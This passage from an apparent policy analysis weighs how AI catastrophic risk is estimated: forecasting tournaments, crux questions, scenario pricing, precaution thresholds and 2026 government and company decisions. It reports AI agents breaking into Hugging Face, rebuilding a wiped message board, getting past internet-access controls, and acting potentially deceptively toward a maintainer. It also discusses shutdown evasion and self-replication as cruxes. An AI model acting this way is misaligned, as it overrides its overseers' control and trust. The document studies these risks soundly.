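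They also doubted that a good record on ordinary questions could rescue these estimates, because scoring hardly punishes mistakes about very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives every rare disaster a 1% chance and another gives 0.1%. Each disaster that fails to occur favours the second forecaster by

0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009.

The record would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1 only after both had forecast about 330 unrelated disasters and none had happened. No one has a record like that on existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a political problem as well as a technical one. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

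The tournament's results support much of this argument. Months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement between the two groups, and accuracy on short-range questions did not show who was better at judging long-term risk. A literature review summarised by Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, found that probability calculations were very common in writing about existential risk from AI, and criticised them for suggesting that people can calculate the future.

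An essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to the focus on extinction. It is sceptical of p(doom) but accepts that governments, criminals and other groups could use AI to do terrible damage. It argues that the debate has neglected plausible catastrophes in favour of far-fetched ones, and that a nuclear war AI helped bring about would be unthinkable even if many people survived. This is a strong point for a near-term assessment, because most of the deaths that AI could plausibly cause in three years would come from events far short of extinction. A low p(doom) is compatible with a fairly high chance of such an event.

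Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that governments have to judge the risk anyway, because even leaving a technology alone assumes that its risk is acceptably low. An estimate of 3% lets other people ask how it was reached, which is difficult with a word like "unlikely". This is a good reason to state estimates as numbers, though it doesn't make them accurate.

A better reply is that the criticism applies mainly to events that are both rare and far in the future. Forecasters can be scored within months or years on questions such as when a model will pass a virology test or how many novices will complete a laboratory task. Those scores have already exposed large errors.

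Forecasts may also be more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the overall level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If both figures were ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk, though nobody has tested that comparison either.

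### Pricing imagined disasters

None of these methods can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this weakness. It borrows from the American terrorism-insurance programme, which makes insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. One exercise described a car bomb in Atlanta with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium-137, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind. Insurers had to work out what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

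Carpenter and colleagues want to estimate unprecedented harms from advanced AI in three stages. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round should move some events from the third group to the second.

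Their starting point is a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events arrive at a steady rate and their size does not depend on how many there are, the average loss is simply the expected number of events times the average loss per event. With invented figures, a scenario that has a 1-in-500 chance each year and would cost $50 billion adds $100 million to the average yearly loss. Another with a 1-in-50 chance and a cost of $1 billion adds $20 million. An estimate that relied only on past events would put both at zero.

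Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions about costs, repeating the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. They also think it can calm exaggerated fears, because a vaguely feared harm may look much less probable once someone has to write out every step.

For the process to work, the writers who imagine the disasters must be independent of the underwriters who price them. Otherwise a writer who has spent weeks on a vivid story may persuade the underwriters to believe it. The stories need enough causal detail to show what would have prevented the disaster, and the teams should work on several kinds of risk at once. Governments or companies would also have to keep the teams running for years, since a single round would leave most possibilities unexamined.

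Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to assume that the bomb went off and estimate the damage, which they could do because they knew which buildings and workers they covered, but they did not have to estimate how often such bombs explode. An underwriter pricing an AI-assisted epidemic would also need to know how likely the epidemic was, and would have to get that estimate from people like Parry and colleagues' forecasters, the middle half of whom gave answers from 0.005% to 1%.

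## Finding the evidence that would change minds

Estimates of AI risk differ widely, so an assessor needs to know what evidence would bring them closer together. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. In 2023, after experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of its first tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people from both sides to look for cruxes together.

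### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The institute published the results in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

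The two groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for a million years. Participants debated on a private forum and in fortnightly calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned person spent 31.

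Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned people lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of a change outside the study, where governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's main points, that human survival also requires many things to go right.

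The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, and slower change would give people more time to notice a danger and respond.

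### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues compared possible cruxes by calculating each question's *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. They give the example of Alice, an imaginary forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will replicate itself and avoid being shut down. She will raise her catastrophe estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

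Her possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

If they averaged 25%, she would already have reason to believe 25%. The value of information therefore cannot be the average change, which is always zero. It has to measure the size of the changes in both directions. For a move from an estimate *p* to a new estimate *q*, Rosenberg and colleagues use

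q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's rise to 28% scores 0.0080 and her fall to 15.7% scores 0.0027. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

If she could find out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the same formula would give 0.217. Her question therefore has about 2% of the value of perfect knowledge, which is close to the score of the best 2030 questions for the concerned group.

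Sceptics should expect their estimates to change less. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. A sceptic who says that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would change their mind much may therefore be consistent rather than stubborn.

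### The main cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 into questions that people answered in about ten minutes, and gave four questions about an hour each. The table shows eight of the most relevant questions. For each, it gives the median probability that the event would happen by 2030 and the median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The groups' initial estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%.

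| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
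| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
| AI shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15% | 5% | 18% | 0.22% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

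The study also lists a crux called "evidence of misalignment", which is the ten-minute version of the first question. The concerned group put its probability at 40% when they answered quickly, instead of 25%.

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned person's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that if these researchers could not convince him now, he might have no reason to change his mind if they later changed theirs.

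Questions about faster American economic growth and a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release had no value of information for the median person in either group. The question about a mathematical breakthrough had none for the median sceptic and little for the concerned. The sceptics thought such a breakthrough more likely than the concerned did. Pointing to AI's mathematical achievements as evidence of danger is therefore unlikely to persuade a sceptic of this kind, who may have expected them.

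With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise. The answers could also change a lot with more time. After ten minutes of thought, the median concerned person said that two escalating disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point, presumably because some people expected such disasters to make governments act. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

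### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The evaluator question was the best crux the groups shared. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned person, one of the question's two versions would reduce disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the effect on a typical pair, called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
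|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluator finds all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. Averaging their odds geometrically gives 22%. The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

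which is only about one point smaller than before. The study compares the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%.

A positive finding would widen the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because Yael's worry would rise a lot and Blake's hardly at all. They expect to end up slightly closer only because a negative finding is more likely and would reassure Yael. The crux therefore narrows disagreement mainly by reassuring concerned people if years pass without these abilities appearing.

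Blake is less responsive than some other sceptics. One, called Kim in the study, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5% and wrote that an "AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing". Another, James, thought the abilities might exist only "in a very weak" form and that people would respond by strengthening their defences. The concerned participants also disagreed. Ume would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would be unlikely to reveal its abilities in a test, so one that did was probably safe. Because people draw opposite conclusions from the same finding, it cannot bring all their estimates closer together.

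It would also be surprising if one question settled everything, because two people who agree on what a test will show and what the result would mean already agree about most of the risk. Several surprises together might change people's views much more than any single one, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to such a combination.

### Where the cruxes stood in December 2026

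Most of these questions have a 2030 deadline, and a panel would have to rule on some of them. The short descriptions are misleading about whether an event has happened, so the table compares the public evidence with each question's full criteria.

| Crux | What the criteria require | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's finding | METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation, in real conditions or a close simulation | Partly met at most: agents gained resources in July, but METR's account of the break-in does not establish all three abilities |
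| Escalating disasters | One event with 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then, within three years, one with 100,000 deaths or $10 billion | Not met, as far as anyone has publicly shown |
| AI writing AI | An AI system, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | Not met on public evidence: people assign the research that agents do at AI companies |
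| New mathematics | AI supplies the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | Claimed but unsettled |
| Disabling a power-seeking system | Developers try to disable or destroy their own system, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | The behaviour occurred; whether the response counts is disputable |
| Deceiving experts | A leading model demonstrates sustained deception of human experts | Not clearly met: the best-known attempt failed |
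| Researchers' estimates | Three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say that theirs have halved | No sign of it |
| Superforecasters' estimate | The 2022 tournament's superforecasters give a median of at least 5% in a new survey | Open until 2030 |

The criterion for disabling a system requires both power-seeking behaviour and an attempt by the developers to disable or destroy the system. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking, taking large amounts of computing power and getting round developers' attempts to restrict a system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did at least the first of these, and they also rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's repairs had wiped it. Stopping a test run ends the work of many copies of a model but leaves the model itself intact, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether it counts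 as disabling the system.

Under the criterion for disasters, economic damage is enough even if nobody dies, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. More than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers must also believe that the event would not have reached the threshold without AI developed after 2022. The study excludes drone attacks in Ukraine because similar violence could have happened anyway. By the same reasoning, deaths from software-selected targets in Gaza or Iran would count only if the panel thought they would not have reached the threshold without the software.

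The mathematics question may be the closest to a yes. The Riemann hypothesis, which Zvi Mowshowitz credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving in late November, is on both lists of problems. The claim would count only if the proof were correct and the panel agreed that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system. Even then, the study suggests few participants would change their estimates of catastrophe by much.

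The deception criterion requires a demonstrated ability to deceive. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent behaved in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a software maintainer, but the maintainer rejected its code. This is stronger evidence of a propensity to deceive than of an ability to fool an expert.

Two of the five named alignment researchers have recently spoken about the risk, and neither sounded reassured. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Without their 2023 estimates on the same question, we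 can't tell exactly how much either researcher's view has changed.

### What people say would move them

The sceptics in the study doubted long theoretical arguments, but said they would worry about a real system that had dangerous abilities or caused serious harm by itself. Two of them said in later interviews that they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do, because they expected the gains from learning from text to run out.

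The concerned gave more weight to theory than the sceptics did. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most experts accepted would have cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, and left the sceptics' estimate unchanged. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about this difference. One thought that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because past events don't support their prediction. Another replied that this didn't make theoretical arguments any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records was a strong sign the arguments were weak. Both points seem right. The concerned may have no better kind of argument, but others still have reason to discount it.

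Public critics sometimes ask for an argument instead. Gary Marcus, for example, wants a careful explanation of how AI would kill every human, and no incident short of catastrophe would supply one. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might change his view of AI's dangers, but it wouldn't answer his objection about extinction.

The most useful public exchange was between Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, and several of the people behind *AI 2027*. In a joint article in Asterisk magazine in November 2025, they agreed that existing benchmarks would probably soon reach their ceilings and that AI might still fail at mundane tasks. A record benchmark score or a failed flight booking would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that could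 replace a person at almost any work, and that such a system would not be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future.

That condition would settle much of their dispute, but perhaps only after the most dangerous period had begun. An earlier test would be whether AI greatly speeds up AI research, since the *AI 2027* side expects companies to use their own models to build stronger ones. METR's investigation of Anthropic's faster progress is relevant, but the cause of the speed-up is disputed.

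People don't always predict well what will change their minds. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. But during the same eight weeks, several of them lowered their estimates substantially because politicians were paying more attention to AI.

### Whether opinion moved after the summer

The break-ins of summer 2026 resembled the demonstrations that the study's sceptics had asked for. A survey of the same people before and after the break-ins would be very informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

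A survey of 1,580 AI researchers came out in September 2026, but the answers predate that summer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, explains that AI Impacts, a research group, collected them in December 2024. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, so researchers had become more worried well before any of the break-ins. About 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they publish less at the conferences the survey sampled from.

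In a later report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) says that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is a preference about policy, and a researcher can support a slowdown without having raised their estimate of the danger, for example because they think caution has little downside.

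Public polls taken during a week of alarming headlines have a similar problem, because they cannot show how much opinion has changed or whether the change will last. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report, describes one such survey of 2,100 American adults, taken between 13 and 15 September, less than a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. It found that 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain. It also found that 48% supported a pause in advanced AI development, while 31% wanted development to continue. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

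Journalists noticed a shift. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article suggested that people might remember those two months as the time when fears of AI doom entered the public mind. It also mentions that in late spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Those answers predate the July break-in, so asking the panel the same question again would provide the missing before-and-after comparison.

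Interviews with insiders are no substitute for that evidence. Smartmania describes a series of interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly one in two. Palisade Research, the organisation behind the series, found interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample. Many worked on safety teams, so they may have been just as worried a year earlier.

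### Stating the odds in advance

After an incident, each side can usually explain why it expected something similar. Coxon called the July break-in concrete proof that AI can go rogue, while others saw it as a predictable result of weak security. Each side can prevent such after-the-fact explanations by stating beforehand how probable an event is on its view. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of those two probabilities. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of the probabilities that it wouldn't happen.

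The 2023 forecasts allow this calculation for several cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds all three abilities | 25 to 1 for the concerned | 1.3 to 1 for the sceptics |
| Two escalating disasters | 20 to 1 for the concerned | 1.05 to 1 for the sceptics |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | 6 to 1 for the concerned | 1.4 to 1 for the sceptics |
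| AI writes and deploys better AI unasked | 5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.1 to 1 for the sceptics |
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | 2 to 1 for the sceptics | 1.1 to 1 for the concerned |

These ratios compare the two groups' expectations about AI in 2030. An observer who gave the groups even odds before seeing the evaluator's finding should afterward be about 96% confident that the concerned group had the better picture of where AI was heading. That group's 25% estimate of catastrophe by 2100 could still be wrong, because it also depends on what happens after 2030.

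If a neutral panel ruled that OpenAI's response in July amounted to disabling a power-seeking system, the same observer should move from even odds to 6 to 1. The ruling matters because the sceptics may have pictured a more alarming event when they gave this outcome a 5% chance. An event is useful evidence only if the two sides also agree beforehand on what would count as that event and who will decide. A panel drawn entirely from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, may not satisfy every sceptic.

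Several recent warnings include dates but no probabilities. Kommersant reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of uncontrolled models could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the event between about March and September 2027. The damage could meet the 2023 study's threshold for a single disaster, but one such event would not meet its criterion for escalating disasters, which requires two.

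A quiet September 2027 would be harder to interpret, because Amodei's claim concerns what could happen. Suppose he meant a 20% chance and a sceptic gave it 1%. The absence of such an attack would then favour the sceptic by

0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24,

which is a small shift. Amodei was also calling for a slowdown, so companies might prevent the attack by taking his advice. A fair forecast would need to state one probability for a world in which they slowed down and another for a world in which they did not.

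Events less dramatic than extinction can be better tests. Suppose both sides estimated the chance that, within a year, an outside evaluator would confirm that an agent doing ordinary office work had broken into a computer system without being told to. If the concerned said 40% and the sceptics 10%, a confirmed case would favour the concerned by 4 to 1, and a year without one would favour the sceptics by 1.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but an observer would learn more from either result than from another year without an extinction. The result would also help show whether faulty tests or persistent models caused the summer's break-ins, provided that evaluators had enough access to find such a case.

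The laboratory trial with novices came close to this standard. Forecasters recorded their predictions before they knew the result, so they could not later dismiss it by claiming they had expected it.

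## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Many of the cruxes may stay open until 2030, but governments and AI companies have to decide what to do before then. The International AI Safety Reports call this the evidence dilemma. According to Xavier's (2026) summary of the 2026 edition in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The first edition, published in January 2025, also said that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could make some harms impossible to prevent.

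Whether an assessment is realistic depends on the decision it serves. A family will buy a smoke alarm without any sign of a fire, but would want much stronger evidence before moving out. Similarly, a 1% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack might justify making companies report incidents, but not shutting them down. People who say that nobody can assess the danger realistically often mean that nobody can estimate it precisely, and many decisions don't need a precise estimate.

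### When a precaution pays

A precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost divided by the loss the precaution would prevent:

p > C / (r × L),

where *p* is the yearly probability of the harm, *C* is the yearly cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *r* is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve a $100 billion harm. American regulators commonly value the prevention of one death at about $13 million, so a harm of that size could be about 7,700 deaths with no other damage. The measure pays if the yearly probability is above

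1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%.

If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the choice remains undecided. For a $10 trillion harm, however, the threshold is only 0.02%, and every estimate in that range is above it.

| Yearly chance of the harm | Yearly benefit if the harm is $100 billion | Yearly benefit if the harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
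| 5% | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |

Better evidence is worth paying for when it could change the decision. An official who faces the $100 billion harm might think its probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so the official should adopt the measure, for an expected gain of $275 million a year. If the official could learn the right figure before deciding, they would adopt the measure only if it was 5%, and the expected gain would be $750 million a year. Perfect evidence would therefore be worth $475 million a year, which is 250 times what Active Site's laboratory trial cost. If the harm is $10 trillion, the official should adopt the measure at either figure, so finding out which is right has no value for this decision.

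The official can use the same numbers to decide when waiting makes sense. Suppose the official is planning for ten years, and a study will provide the right figure after three.

| Choice | Expected gain, $100 billion harm | Expected gain, $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the measure for all ten years | $2.75 billion | $1,265 billion |
| Wait three years, then decide | $5.25 billion | $886 billion |
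| Start now, and reconsider after three years | $6.08 billion | $1,265 billion |

These sums exclude interest and the cost of the study, and they hold the yearly risk constant. Starting now is at least as good as any other choice if the official can stop later. If the measure cannot be undone, waiting is better for the smaller harm and much worse for the larger one. A reversible precaution therefore needs less evidence than a permanent one, even if both cost the same each year.

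### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Richards and colleagues compared the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, objecting that someone who wants to justify a measure can invent a small probability and multiply it by an enormous loss. If each life is valued at $13 million, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of about $100,000 trillion. A measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would then be worth its cost if the yearly chance of extinction was above about one in 50 million. Nobody can tell whether the true figure is above that, so the calculation could be used to justify almost any measure.

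The formula would also justify opposite policies. One person argues that a pause in AI development would prevent extinction, while another argues that it would let a reckless government build dangerous AI first. Both can put the same enormous loss into the formula, so the size of the loss gives no reason to prefer either policy. Choosing between them requires evidence about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

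Part of the problem disappears when the choice is between two measures against the same harm. The benefit per dollar of a measure is

p × r × L / C,

and *p* and *L* are the same for both measures, so they cancel. Suppose one measure removes half the risk for $1 billion and another removes a fifth of it for $100 million. The cheaper one removes four times as much risk per dollar, whatever the risk is. But this comparison cannot show how much to spend in total, or whether the money would do more good against malaria.

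The objection is decisive against applying the rule to extinction, because the probabilities there are based on so little evidence. It is weaker for harms like an epidemic or a large cyberattack in the next three years, because past events and laboratory trials at least narrow the range of defensible estimates.

### Measures that help on most views

Another way around the dispute over probabilities is to look for measures that are useful whoever is right. Xavier argues that rules should work whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up, because current evidence cannot rule out any of the three.

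Incident reporting is the clearest example. It would supply many of the missing cases, and if companies also had to report how much people use their systems, it would supply the missing data on exposure. Sceptics should want this as much as anyone, since a low count would then be real evidence of safety. Outside testing is a second example, because it can expose a company that exaggerates its model's capabilities as well as one that hides them. A third is resilience, the ability to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the failure comes from an attack using AI, an attack without it or an accident.

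Some of these measures already have fairly broad support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring AI companies to write and publish plans for managing severe risks. California and New York have such laws, and lawmakers in several other states have proposed them.

Even a cheap measure has to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. If a reporting system costs $20 million a year and would prevent half of a $100 billion harm, it is worth funding when the annual probability of that harm is above 0.04%, a threshold below even the lowest estimate in the example. If it would prevent only a twentieth of the harm, the threshold rises to 0.4%, and some sceptics would be right to reject the system because their estimates are lower than that. The case for reporting would then depend on the value of what people learned from it.

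A more practical problem with outside testing is that a law could require tests that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

Xavier also proposes agreeing in advance on triggers that would automatically start stricter controls, such as a model reaching a specified capability or incidents following a specified pattern. This lets a government delay an expensive measure without having to restart the debate when the evidence arrives. However, a poor test could trigger controls on a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

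### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Most people want policy to be based on evidence, but they disagree about what a government may do before the evidence is strong. In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because companies choose what to disclose, industry pays for much of the research, and new harms are harder to document than those with precedents. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence to delay regulation. The researchers wanted the first AI rules to help people find and study the risks, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

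In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He then asked three academic leaders for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, took no position on any particular bill. It accepted modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence alongside observed harms.

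Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the science of AI is young. In medicine it is often possible to insist on randomised trials, but researchers do not yet have rigorous methods for evaluating AI. The group recommended policies that generate evidence: public reporting by companies, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Bommasani and a larger group made a similar case in the journal Science later that year.

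Both camps want early rules to produce information, so they are closer than their papers' titles suggest and differ mostly in emphasis. Casper and his co-authors worry mainly about people using calls for evidence as a reason to do nothing. The California group shares that worry but gives more weight to matching each intervention to the evidence for it.

Sceptics can fairly answer the tobacco comparison by pointing out that tobacco companies were hiding evidence of deaths that had already happened, whereas the worst AI harms are still forecasts. A low standard of proof can also help an industry's largest companies, which can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking this advantage.

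An evidence-generating policy must also meet Amodei's condition, quoted in Lawfare, that the search for evidence be honest enough that "it could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". A reporting law cannot meet this condition if it collects only alarming events, but it could if it also collects the number of runs, users and failed attempts. A government should then be willing to relax a rule if repeated trials find no uplift.

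Some governments may be going further and shifting the burden of proof to companies. Inshe.tv, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Italy now punishes companies that fail to guarantee safety and human oversight of their AI systems. It also reports that when someone is injured, Italian courts assume AI caused the harm until the company shows otherwise. That would matter a great deal in cases like the chatbot lawsuits, where causation is hard to establish.

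### What governments and companies decided in 2026

By December 2026 the US government and several AI companies had restricted or delayed models on incomplete evidence.

| Decision | Evidence behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The US government restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The models' capabilities | Binding, for nearly three weeks |
| The US government delays the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models | Binding; OpenAI split access into restricted tiers |
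| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | Its own agents' break-ins and escapes | The company's choice |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The company's choice |
| Six companies sign the White House accord, September | Incidents and warnings about the pace of AI | Voluntary |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No specific incident | The company's choice |

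No one waited for an injury before making these decisions. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. In June the government used export controls to force the suspension of Anthropic's two models. Fortune (2026) described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the restrictions.

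OpenAI had more direct evidence, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September, after an agent had got past controls on its internet access. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI decided on 28 September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI could reverse all these decisions, which makes them easier to defend on weak evidence. But its customers and competitors had no say in them, and it could resume whenever it judged its own safeguards good enough.

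The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump, and it relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Auditing is useful on most views of the risk, but if a company can ignore its auditor, the audit provides information without much protection.

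### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was privately circulating a draft law on Capitol Hill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

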